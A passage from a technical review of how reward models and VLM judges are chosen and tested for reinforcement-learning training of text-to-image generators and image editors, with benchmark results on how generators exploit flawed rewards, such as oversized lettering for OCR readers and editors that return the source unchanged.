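PickScore and HPS are versions of CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers), and the score measures how closely the two vectors agree. PickScore and HPS were fine-tuned on human comparisons, so their scores reflect visual appeal as well as the match between text and image. ImageReward is built on a different network, BLIP, which processes the words of the prompt and the parts of the image together before producing a score. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network that receives only CLIP's image vector, not the prompt, so it does not lower the score of an attractive picture that shows the wrong subject.

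PickScore and HPSv2 have about one billion parameters each, so scoring adds little compute to training. But they represent a whole image as a single vector, which seems to record which things are present much better than how they are arranged. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Getting Space Right* on 5,572 pairs of images. For each pair, they changed one spatial requirement in a prompt and used the same generator to make one image from the original prompt and one from the changed prompt. They kept the pair only if a VLM and then human annotators confirmed that the first image met the original prompt and the second violated it. An evaluator is right when it ranks the first image higher.

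PickScore was right on 81.1% of all pairs and HPSv2 on 83.1%. On pairs that differed in two-dimensional position, such as left and right, PickScore and unmodified CLIP both scored 50.6% and HPSv2 scored 46.8%, against 50% for guessing. The published percentages imply that only 79 pairs tested position. The standard error is therefore between five and six points, so none of the three scores is distinguishable from chance. The evaluators' overall scores depend on easier pairs, such as those in which an object is missing, where HPSv2 reached 94.0%. An aesthetic predictor that doesn't receive the prompt scored 51.6% overall, which suggests that the two images in a pair were about equally attractive and that the other evaluators had to use the prompt.

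A generator trained on PickScore to draw "a cat to the left of a dog" would therefore be rewarded for a more attractive cat, but not consistently for putting the cat on the left. Other evaluators may reveal little about such failures. Liu and colleagues' PickScore run ended in diversity collapse, yet ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.24 and UnifiedReward, a VLM-based scorer, rose from 3.33 to 3.57. They think the quality scores did not fall because PickScore overlaps with the metrics they used to check it.

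### Vision-language models as evaluators

A VLM can serve as an evaluator in several ways. UnifiedReward fine-tunes one to write out its scores, and researchers often use the resulting model to rate alignment with the prompt, coherence and style from 1 to 5. HPSv3 converts a VLM's internal representation of the image and prompt into a single preference score. Other evaluators give the VLM a question such as "does this image match the prompt?" and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score.

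These models take more compute to run. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) used eight A100 GPUs to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and eight more to serve the seven-billion-parameter UnifiedReward.

The extra size does not guarantee better spatial judgement. On Tan and colleagues' position pairs, UnifiedReward was right 57.0% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose VLM, scored 48.1%, and its 235-billion-parameter relative scored 67.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 63.3%, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 97.5%. Knowing that an evaluator is a VLM is therefore not enough to choose it, since two VLMs from the same company can differ by more than 30 points in accuracy on the property a developer wants to reward.

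Tan and colleagues also used several evaluators to pick the best of multiple images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without training the model. Accuracy on a spatial benchmark was 70.8% without selection, 71.3% with HPSv3 and 71.4% with UnifiedReward. For position alone, HPSv3's picks scored 66.4%, compared with 66.6% without selection. Selection is much weaker optimisation than training and does not let the generator find the evaluator's mistakes. But an evaluator that cannot pick the correctly arranged image from several candidates is unlikely to help train a generator to produce it.

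A checklist makes the VLM's task more specific. The Microsoft report *Lens* (2026) describes a 3.8-billion-parameter generator whose developers used this approach with DiffusionNFT. GPT-4.1 wrote ten prompt-specific criteria for each of 8,406 training prompts. The developers added an eleventh to every list, on whether the whole image is structurally coherent and physically plausible. GPT-4.1-mini then scored each image against its list. Each training step used 48 prompts with 24 images per prompt, so GPT-4.1-mini scored about 207,000 images over 180 steps.

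The checklist separates requirements that a single preference score would combine, and the eleventh criterion covers some of what a prompt leaves unstated. But a reward can improve only what the training prompts lead the generator to attempt. When the developers left out the prompts that asked for written text, the average score on a text-rendering benchmark was 0.832 instead of 0.869.

A checklist can still miss faults such as oversaturated colour if no criterion covers them. The grader must also detect the faults that the criteria do describe, which the earlier LLaVA-based reward failed to do when it accepted a written number as a count. If a grader marked each of eleven criteria only as met or unmet, there would be just twelve possible totals, and a group in which every image met every criterion would provide no signal. Lens's benchmark gains, including a GenEval score of 0.930, don't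 show whether its generator also learned to satisfy GPT-4.1-mini in ways that a person would reject.

Tan and colleagues give some evidence that training on question-based rewards can improve instruction following while making images less appealing, at least as measured by two preference models. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on GenEval-2, a benchmark that supplies specific questions for each prompt. The average over seven benchmark scores rose from 78.4 to 81.2, but the preference scores fell, ImageReward from 0.740 to 0.241 and HPSv2 from 0.283 to 0.226.

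### Rules applied to an object detector

GenEval's rules turn an object detector's findings into a reward. For counting, Liu and colleagues give it as

$$r=1-\frac{|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects detected and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number requested. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds five, the reward is 0.75. For colour and position, an image earns part of the reward if the number of objects is right and the remainder if the colour or position is right too.

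These rules don't cover the background, the lighting or the number of legs on each giraffe. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, trained FLUX.1-dev on this reward with Flow-GRPO. The GenEval score rose from 0.62 to 0.89, but the images became almost like flat drawings, with plain backgrounds and objects out of proportion. A detector can presumably recognise a clean silhouette on an empty background more easily than an animal half hidden by grass.

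A VLM that checks only whether the image matches the prompt would not have detected this. UnifiedReward's alignment score rose from 3.30 to 3.45 over the same run, although its style score fell from 3.24 to 3.09. GenEval prompts can be as simple as "a photo of a wine glass and a bear", so an image can lose all its scenery and still match the prompt.

Published results disagree on how well GenEval training transfers to other prompts. Liu and colleagues trained with a KL penalty and found good transfer. After training on 60 kinds of object, accuracy on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A generator trained to draw two to four objects improved from 0.13 to 0.48 at drawing five or six. On a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for two-dimensional arrangement rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the texture score fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

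Tan and colleagues trained the same base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on the same GenEval reward. The model's average across seven scores fell from 78.4 to 51.9, and its ImageReward score fell from 0.740 to −1.317. The average for BAGEL, a different generator, fell less, from 83.2 to 77.5. Tan and colleagues propose a replacement for the GenEval reward, so they had a reason to look for its failures. A VLM supplied the benchmark scores, but losses this large are hard to attribute to the VLM's judging.

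A likely reason for the difference is how strongly training restrained the generator. In Liu and colleagues' own run without a KL penalty, ImageReward fell from 0.87 to 0.44 on general prompts and UnifiedReward from 3.33 to 2.94, while both rose with the penalty. Training length could also matter. Both papers used the same detector rules, so a developer can't tell from GenEval accuracy alone which outcome a run has produced.

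Tan and colleagues' replacement, SpatialCritic, lets a VLM call a detector, a depth estimator and other tools when it is unsure of a spatial claim. It chose correctly on 95.1% of their test pairs, though its training pairs were produced by the same procedure. Used as the reward for Flow-GRPO, with no other change to the training, it raised the seven-score average from 78.4 to 81.9. SpatialScore, a learned reward that had chosen correctly on 87.5% of the pairs, raised the average to 80.8, so SpatialCritic's large advantage in judging pairs led to only a small advantage in training.

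### Larger letters and emptier scenes

Text rendering has the simplest reward in common use. A text reader (optical character recognition, or OCR) transcribes the image, and the program counts the single-character changes needed to turn the transcription into the requested text. With $N_e$ for that count and $N_{\text{ref}}$ for the length of the requested text, Liu and colleagues write

$$r=\max\Big(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\Big)$$

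If the prompt asks for a car with "speed" on its side and the reader finds "sped", the one missing character out of five gives a reward of 0.8. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the letters, but the reader's accuracy varies with their size and angle. Wang, Chen and colleagues show an image whose text looks correct to a person but is so slanted that it scored only 0.50. A generator can raise that score by straightening or enlarging the letters without correcting any spelling.

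The supplement to *GDRO* describes Flow-GRPO making letters larger, bolder and straighter while other parts of the scene shrink or vanish. In one case, a map turned into a giant banner and lost all its map features. The prompts ask for more than lettering (a suitcase on a rustic table in window light, for example), so the missing scenery is also a failure to follow the prompt. The text-recognition model used as the evaluator only transcribes text, so its score doesn't account for the missing scenery.

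Wang, Chen and colleagues showed 21 people 20 sets of images. Each set had one image from the untrained FLUX.1-dev, two from different stages of Flow-GRPO training and one from their own method, GDRO. The participants picked a winner for text accuracy, match with the prompt and general quality, or declared a tie between the three trained versions.

| Version | OCR score | Votes for best match with prompt | Votes for best quality |
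|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Tie between trained versions | – | 13.8% | 7.1% |

For text accuracy, 82.6% of the votes were for a tie. People saw little difference in the spelling, so the rise from 0.87 to 0.95 mostly reflects letters that were easier for the machine to read. Over the same stretch of training, Flow-GRPO's share of the quality votes fell by more than half. The sample is small, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but the direction is clear on both questions.

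UnifiedReward was less sensitive than the participants to the decline in prompt alignment. At step 160, participants already thought the untrained model matched the prompt better, but UnifiedReward still gave the trained model a slightly higher alignment score (3.29 against 3.26). By step 400, the trained model's score had dropped to 3.12.

GDRO reached an OCR score of 0.87 without losing votes, so a higher score does not require enormous letters. GDRO trains only on images that the untrained model made in advance, 16 for each prompt, so it may have had less opportunity to learn that ever larger letters keep raising the score. It could still exploit the OCR reader in another way. When one run was allowed to move further from the original model, it reached a score of 0.85 after 100 steps with images full of stripes, because the words still looked right.

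The damage can extend to other prompts, as in He and colleagues' text-rendering run. When Liu and colleagues trained on text accuracy without a KL penalty, scores on general prompts fell from 4.07 to 3.66 for DeQA and from 0.87 to 0.58 for ImageReward. With the penalty, text accuracy was 0.92 instead of 0.93, and neither score fell noticeably.

### One generator trained on four different rewards

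Most of these results come from different generators and training set-ups, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the evaluator from everything else. Hong and colleagues, in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, held the rest constant. They trained Janus-Pro-1B on one set of prompts for about 3,000 steps and changed only the reward. The four rewards were:

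- HPS;
- Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects named in a text;
- a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, which they call ORM;
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

During training they also recorded scores from evaluators outside the reward. In general, the generator improved on evaluators similar to its own reward and got worse on others. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score and lowered the detector and alignment scores. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM had the opposite effect. PickScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The published HPS curves stop at step 1,200 because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

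The images fit this pattern. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colour, while training on either of the two alignment rewards produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still too saturated. All four generators drew distorted structures, such as impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

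Hong and colleagues treat these distortions as a universal form of reward hacking, but the evidence better supports the more modest claim that none of the rewards removed them. A small generator makes such mistakes before any reinforcement learning, and the score that Hong and colleagues designed to detect distortions did not rise meaningfully under any of the four rewards. On WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o to rate images, HPS raised the small model's realism from 0.355 to 0.452. With the larger Janus-Pro-7B, the same reward lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475. One explanation is that the small model had so much room for improvement that even a flawed reward helped, whereas the larger one started with more realism that the reward could reduce.

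Janus-Pro is an autoregressive generator, which builds an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes a sentence. It has no denoising steps and no equivalent of Flow-GRPO's random sampler or Gaussian step probabilities, so Hong and colleagues' training results apply to flow-matching models only by analogy. The analogy looks reasonable for detector rewards, since FLUX.1-dev also lost its scenery when trained on GenEval. That similarity doesn't establish whether a flow-matching model would collapse under HPS, or how quickly.

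### Whether evaluators notice distorted images

Hong and colleagues also tested the evaluators without training a generator. They assembled 202 pairs, each with a clean image and a visibly flawed one for the same prompt, and checked which image each evaluator scored higher. A correct ranking counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a wrong ranking as 0.

| Evaluator | Right | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
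| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

An evaluator that gave every image the same score would get 0.5 under this rule, and so, on average, would one that guessed. Grounding DINO comes close to giving every image the same score. Its reward depends on whether it finds the requested objects in the requested arrangement, and it can still detect a chair with a bent leg as a chair, so two images that meet the same conditions get identical scores. ORM's score is a probability and could take any value from 0 to 1, but it produces ties because in the published examples it is usually exactly 0 or 1. UnifiedReward's 92 ties probably arise because VLMs tend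 to write coarse scores.

HPS never produces ties because its scores are continuous, but it was wrong almost half the time. For "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", it gave the clean image 0.329 and the flawed one 0.336.

Ties and wrong rankings have different effects in training. If an evaluator ignores duplicated limbs, the flaw can spread only by accident or because it accompanies something the evaluator rewards. If the evaluator scores the flawed images higher, the generator learns to duplicate limbs from every group that contains both kinds of image. An accuracy near 0.5 can therefore describe a harmless evaluator or one that ranks the flawed image higher on nearly half the prompts, so the counts of ties and wrong rankings are more informative than the accuracy.

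UnifiedReward looks better on this reading. It was right in 86 (78%) of the 110 pairs where it scored the two images differently, compared with 68% for ImageReward. With only 202 pairs, the overall accuracies of 0.65 and 0.68 are too close to tell apart.

The results for Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, another image-quality network, are more worrying, because both scored the flawed image above the clean one more often than the reverse. Random choices would produce a split as uneven as Aesthetic Score's about 2% of the time. Either these evaluators reward something about distortion, or the flawed images in this set also tended to be richer or more colourful. If the pairs differed in more than the flaw, the test can't separate these explanations.

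An evaluator that does well on fixed pairs can still be exploited during training. ImageReward did best of the established evaluators on these pairs, but training against it with ReFL produced a very high score and a poor human ranking. Hong and colleagues' own evaluator, ArtifactReward, reached 0.80 on the pairs and is meant to supplement other rewards.

### A check to run before training

A developer can run the same kind of test for the flaws that matter in a particular project, at a small fraction of the cost of a training run. For each flaw, the developer collects pairs of images that differ as little as possible except in that flaw, then counts how often the evaluator ranks the better image higher.

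Suppose the firm that wants boats with names on their bows fears oversized lettering. It writes 100 prompts for boats, shopfronts and book covers, and makes one good image for each, with the correct text at a sensible size. It then uses an image editor to make a flawed twin, with the same words in enormous letters and most of the scene gone. A colleague who doesn't know which image is which confirms that the twin is worse. The firm considers two evaluators, a text reader and a VLM asked how well the image fits the whole prompt. The results are invented:

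| Evaluator | Right | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reader | 8 | 70 | 22 | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 |
| VLM | 71 | 12 | 17 | 0.77 | 0.69–0.85 |

With $w$ right answers and $t$ ties in $n$ pairs, the accuracy and its standard error are

$$A=\frac{w+t/2}{n},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{w+t/4}{n}-A^2\Big)}$$

For the VLM, $A=0.77$ and $s=\sqrt{(0.74-0.593)/100}$, or about 0.038. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of $A$. The text reader's $s$ is smaller, about 0.026, because most of its results are ties.

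The reader favoured the enormous letters in 22 of the 30 pairs that it did not tie. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 1.6% of the time, so the reader does seem to prefer the flaw, even though its overall 0.43 is close to indifference. Flow-GRPO would amplify that preference because it compares images only within a group. The firm still needs the reader to check spelling, but it has a reason not to use it alone. The VLM usually penalises the flaw, though it preferred the worse image in 17 pairs.

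The firm would have learned much less from fewer pairs. Without ties, the standard error is at most $0.5/\sqrt n$, which is 0.10 for 25 pairs, 0.05 for 100 and 0.025 for 400. With 25 pairs, a measured accuracy of 0.70 has an interval from about 0.52 to 0.88, so the evaluator could be nearly useless or very good. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, so 100 pairs from 100 prompts are more informative than 100 pairs from five prompts.

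The choice of test pairs can also mislead. An evaluator that gives all large text a low score would do well on the firm's test but also penalise a poster that needs large text, so the set should include some prompts that call for it. The images should also come from the sampler used in training, because the grain it produces may change the ranking.

Even when the ranking is right, the size of the score difference matters. Suppose the VLM takes off 0.1 points for oversized lettering, while the scores of images from one prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 for other reasons. The flaw then lowers an image's advantage by only a quarter of a standard deviation, and slightly more attractive colour could offset that. The firm can measure this before training by scoring a few ordinary groups and comparing the spread within each group with the average score gap in its pairs.

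The test covers only flaws that someone thought to include, and training produces others. To find them, the firm can do a short diagnostic training run without a KL penalty. It can then show people the highest-scoring images beside images from the model before RL training, using the same prompts and seeds, and ask which are worse. The firm can add any pair on which people and the evaluator disagree to the test.

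## Choosing an evaluator for image-editing training, and how it is exploited

An editing evaluator has to judge whether an edit carries out the instruction and whether it leaves the rest of the source image unchanged. These aims can conflict, as in the earlier red-coat example, and most real edits are imperfect on both. Papers usually call the first property execution or prompt following, and the second consistency. This section calls the second preservation, because one of the main benchmarks uses "semantic consistency" to cover both.

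### Preservation is the harder thing to judge

*EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EditReward-Bench, a test of editing evaluators. It covers 13 kinds of edit, from changing a colour to altering a person's pose, with outputs from 11 editors. For each instruction, two experts ranked five outputs, with ties allowed, on how well they followed the instruction, how well they preserved the rest of the image, and how good they were overall. The rankings gave 3,072 pairs with a clear winner.

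Even experts miss unwanted changes. In a trial of the procedure, experts working alone agreed completely on preservation in 82.9% of cases, while pairs who discussed the images agreed with other pairs in 95.0%. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to small background distortions that one person easily overlooks.

VLMs have more trouble. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each evaluator scored the experts' choice higher. The same team trained the EditScore evaluator.

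| Evaluator | Instruction followed | Rest preserved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8 | 32.5 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.0 | 43.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3 | 56.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 75.5 |
| EditScore-7B, one pass | 59.2 | 59.1 | 65.9 |
| EditScore-7B, average of four passes | 72.2 | 72.0 | 72.7 |

Every general-purpose VLM did worse on preservation than on following the instruction. A pair counts as right only if the better edit gets a strictly higher score, so ties count as wrong, and figures below 50% do not necessarily mean that a model prefers the worse edit. Many of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failures on preservation may be ties. Ties may also explain part of the large gain from averaging four passes, since an average can take more distinct values than a single score.

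*Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with a different measure, the average gap between each evaluator's scores and human scores on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 was off by 0.74 for execution and 1.04 for preservation. Qwen3-VL-8B was off by 0.66 and 1.12, and the 32-billion-parameter version was no better, at 0.69 and 1.14. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with errors of 0.54 and 0.57.

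### Returning the source unchanged

Zhao and colleagues trained an evaluator, FIRM-Edit-8B, to give separate marks for execution and preservation, and used it to train Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, an openly available editor, with DiffusionNFT. With $E$ for execution and $C$ for preservation, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their first reward was a plain average:

$$R=0.5\,E+0.5\,C$$

The editor learned to return images nearly identical to the source. Under the evaluator's prompt, the preservation score depends only on whether anything changed that the instruction did not mention, and explicitly not on whether the edit took place. An untouched source therefore deserves full marks for preservation. A more accurate evaluator would still give them, so the fault is in how the reward combines this score with the score for making the edit.

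An invented example for the edit instruction "make the coat red" shows why the shortcut is rewarded. The last column uses the formula that Zhao and colleagues later adopted.

| Output | $E$ | $C$ | $0.5E+0.5C$ | $0.6E+0.4C$ | $E(0.6+0.4C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source returned unchanged | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Coat slightly redder, face altered | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Coat half red, face and street altered | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
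| New scene with a red coat | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Red coat, one small change elsewhere | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The clean edit in the last row gets the highest reward under every formula, so a perfect optimiser would find it. But an editor that has not yet learned to make clean edits may produce a group containing only the first three outputs. Under the plain average, group normalisation then gives the untouched source an advantage of 1.41 and each attempted edit −0.71. Training pushes the editor towards returning the source unchanged, and the more often it does this, the fewer attempted edits it has to learn from.

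A different weight does not remove the problem. If execution has weight $w$ and preservation $1-w$, an attempted edit beats the untouched source only when

$$wE>(1-w)(1-C)$$

With equal weights, attempting an edit raises the reward only if it gains more in execution than it loses in preservation, which a weak editor often cannot manage. Raising $w$ makes attempts more worthwhile but also reduces the relative penalty for damaging the rest of the picture.

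Zhao and colleagues' replacement, Consistency-Modulated Execution (CME), multiplies the marks:

$$R_{\text{CME}}=E\,(0.6+0.4\,C)$$

The untouched source now scores zero because its execution mark is zero. In the same group of three outputs, its advantage falls from 1.41 to −1.28, while the half-red coat's rises to 1.16. Subtracting CME from the 0.6–0.4 weighted sum leaves $0.4\,C(1-E)$, so the two formulas give the same score to any edit that carries out the whole instruction. For incomplete edits, CME reduces the credit for preservation in proportion to how much of the instruction the editor left undone.

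Zhao and colleagues compared the formulas on two benchmarks. In GEdit-Bench, a VLM scores each edit out of 10 for semantic consistency and for perceptual quality, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the two. Semantic consistency covers both following the instruction and leaving the rest of the image unchanged. ImgEdit uses scores out of 5.

| Reward | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | GEdit overall | ImgEdit |
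|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| $0.5E+0.5C$ | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| $0.6E+0.4C$ | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| CME | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

Training on the plain average ruined the editor, yet that run has the highest perceptual quality in the table, presumably because the source images already looked natural. A developer who monitored only image quality would have picked the worst checkpoint. The overall score of 1.06 is far below 2.86, the geometric mean of the average semantic consistency and average perceptual quality. This can happen if the benchmark takes the geometric mean for each image before averaging and most images score zero for semantic consistency. The figures would fit an editor that ignored about nine in ten instructions.

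The 0.6–0.4 run is harder to interpret. The main text describes it as a milder version of the same shortcut, while the appendix describes an editor that had begun to neglect preservation. The semantic consistency score combines the two faults, so it can't distinguish between them. But CME and this weighted sum treat complete edits identically, so the gap between 6.51 and 7.84 is good evidence that giving credit to failed edits lowered the score, though the comparison relies on single runs.

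CME also has a weakness, because it scores any edit with a positive execution mark above the untouched source, no matter how much else the edit alters. In the invented table, the new scene earns 0.60, well above the half-red coat's 0.35, although many users would find the new scene useless. The trained editor's semantic consistency rose slightly, from 8.15 to 8.25, so it apparently did not exploit this weakness during its 150 training steps, but it might in a longer run.

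The formula also depends on the evaluator detecting when the image hasn't been changed. Only 10 of the 301 images that people scored for execution in Zhao and colleagues' test set have the lowest score, so the average error on that set is weak evidence about this case. A developer can test it directly before training, since the unedited source images are already available. For each of a few hundred training prompts, the developer scores the source, a new picture generated from a description of the desired result, and several ordinary attempts by the current editor. If the source or the new picture regularly gets the highest reward, the editor will probably learn to produce that kind of output.

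### What general-purpose evaluators did to the same editor

Zhao and colleagues also replaced FIRM-Edit-8B with general-purpose VLMs. The overall score on GEdit-Bench rose from 7.54 to 7.69 with Qwen3-VL-8B as the evaluator, and to 7.65 with Qwen3-VL-32B. These gains came from better perceptual quality. Semantic consistency fell in both runs, to 8.04 and 7.94 respectively, so the editors had become slightly worse at editing even though they produced more attractive pictures. On ImgEdit, the editor trained with Qwen3-VL-32B scored 4.28, below the untrained editor's 4.35.

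The general-purpose evaluators gave higher rewards than FIRM-Edit-8B throughout training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the evaluators missing small changes, which fits their large errors on preservation. FIRM-Edit-8B was trained on scores from a pair of VLM calls. The first described every difference between the original and edited images, and the second used that description to score the edit. The reasoning was that VLMs are better at describing differences than at judging an edit directly.

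One result in the comparison looks unrepresentative. The earlier UniWorld-V2 project took its reward from the probabilities that an untrained VLM assigns to possible marks, without asking it to reason first. When Zhao and colleagues used that kind of reward with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the overall score fell from 7.54 to 4.06. But they also list the UniWorld-V2 team's own Qwen-based editor, which scores 7.76 on GEdit-Bench and 4.48 on ImgEdit, where Zhao and colleagues' editor scores 4.42. The UniWorld-V2 editor was trained on about 27,000 samples rather than 2,400, and other settings probably differed too. This kind of reward can therefore fail badly in one set-up without failing in all of them.

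### EditScore, an evaluator taught by GPT-4.1

To train EditScore, Luo and colleagues collected edits from several models and had GPT-4.1 score them for semantic consistency and perceptual quality and give reasons. They dropped instructions that no model had carried out successfully and groups of edits with similar scores, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models of three sizes on the rest. EditScore writes a short justification before giving each score from 0 to 25. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, so, as with CME, an edit that gets zero for semantic consistency gets zero overall.

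They then trained OmniGen2, an open editor, with Flow-GRPO and a KL penalty, changing only the evaluator.

| Evaluator used as reward | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | GEdit overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.72 | 7.20 | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.87 | 6.86 | 6.22 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.89 | 7.21 | 6.42 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.24 | 7.41 | 6.73 | 3.66 |
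| EditScore-7B, four passes | 7.20 | 7.46 | 6.68 | 3.63 |
| EditScore on Qwen3-VL-8B, four passes | 7.27 | 7.77 | 6.89 | 3.62 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that even the largest open VLMs fail to provide an effective reward signal. The table supports this for the 7-billion-parameter model, since the editor trained with it got worse. Training with the 72-billion-parameter model raised both benchmark scores, and on ImgEdit the editor scored within 0.03 of the one trained with EditScore-7B. They base their criticism of this model more on unstable training curves and the smaller gain on GEdit-Bench.

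The editors were also tested on EmuEdit, a dataset unrelated to the training data. Two measures of similarity between the output and the source image rose with EditScore-7B, from 0.876 to 0.900 and from 0.822 to 0.870, but an editor that changed less would raise them too. The measure that compares the output with a description of the desired result hardly moved, from 0.309 to 0.310. The EmuEdit figures alone therefore can't show whether the editor became more careful or just changed less. Semantic consistency also rose on GEdit-Bench, which makes it unlikely that the editor just changed less.

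EditScore's known mistakes suggest what an editor might exploit in a longer training run. Asked to remove a radiator and turn a cat brown, one editor removed the radiator but left severe orange artefacts on the cat, and EditScore gave the result 22 out of 25. Rewards like this could teach an editor to do the easy half of a two-part instruction and neglect the other half. EditScore also gave 0 out of 25 to a subtle retouch for "make the man handsome" because it detected no difference. On portrait retouching, EditScore-7B judged only 28.4% of pairs correctly with one pass and 56.9% with four. For prompts like these, the reward could favour heavy-handed changes because the evaluator detects only obvious ones.

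The extra passes are practical. With eight H100 GPUs serving EditScore-7B, the 576 evaluations in each training step took about 18 seconds, roughly a fifth of the step's total time.

Luo and colleagues also varied the number of sampling steps in training for editing, and the overall score rose from 6.98 with 12 steps to 7.11 with 16 and 7.21 with 20. For generation, Flow-GRPO had found that training with ten steps worked as well as training with forty. Grain from random sampling with few steps may do more harm in editing, because the evaluator compares the output with a clean source and could mistake the grain for an unrequested change.

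Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 rate the same data and trained an evaluator on each set of ratings. GPT-5's ratings agree better with people's, but the editor trained with the GPT-4.1-based evaluator scored higher (6.375 against 6.292). They attribute this to the wider spread of GPT-4.1's ratings and argue that spread can matter more than accuracy. However, the two trained evaluators were almost equally accurate (63.7% and 63.8%), so the experiment doesn't test that claim. Group normalisation also cancels a uniformly wider scale, so a wider spread would help only if it grew more than the evaluator's random error did.

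### Evaluators trained on human comparisons of edits

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, started from human preferences instead of another model's marks. Their evaluator, JRM, is a Qwen3-VL-8B model with two outputs. One is a numerical score, which training fits to 200,000 human comparisons. The other writes an explanation of what is right and wrong with the edit, which training fits to explanations by GPT-5. The loss combines the two tasks:

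$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{LM}},\qquad \alpha=0.7$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}$ is a Bradley–Terry-style ranking loss adjusted for uncertainty about each score, and $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ penalises text that differs from the reference explanation. During editor training, JRM outputs only the score, so it is faster than an evaluator that writes out its reasoning for every image.

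JRM reached 85.1% overall on EditReward-Bench. An editor's gains also grew with the evaluator's accuracy when Yang and colleagues varied only the text that the evaluator learned from:

| Text used alongside the comparisons | Accuracy | GEdit gain | ImgEdit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations shuffled between edits | 68.3% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| None | 79.2% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3% | 0.89 | 0.32 |
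| Matching explanations | 85.1% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The editor was again OmniGen2, trained with Flow-GRPO under nearly the same settings as in the EditScore experiments. Its GEdit-Bench score rose from 6.42 to 7.42 and its ImgEdit score from 3.44 to 3.94. Yang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, which few papers in this field do, and found average gains of 0.95 and 0.48, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.04. The GEdit-Bench gain of 1.00 is therefore slightly above the average, but within one standard deviation of it. On a stronger editor, UniRef-Image-Edit, the gains were only 0.12 and 0.08.

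They also trained OmniGen2 with EditReward, another evaluator fitted to human comparisons (unrelated to EditReward-Bench). OmniGen2 gained 0.77 on GEdit-Bench and 0.19 on ImgEdit, close to its gains with the version of JRM without text. Human comparisons alone seem to account for most of the GEdit-Bench gain, while the explanations made their largest difference on ImgEdit.

*Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an evaluator that works through a checklist. A VLM, Seed-1.5-VL, first splits each instruction into requirements about what to keep, what to change and what general quality to maintain. For the red coat, these might include "the face is unchanged", "the whole coat is red" and "the fabric has natural shading". The evaluator, based on Qwen2.5-VL, checks the edit against each requirement and then writes an overall score.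 This framework and UniWorld-V2's are both called Edit-R1.

After imitating selected examples of such reasoning, the evaluator went through reinforcement learning of its own, on about 10,000 human comparisons. For each pair, it assesses both edits $N$ times. An assessment of the preferred edit, with score $s^w_j$, earns the fraction of the other edit's scores that it beats:

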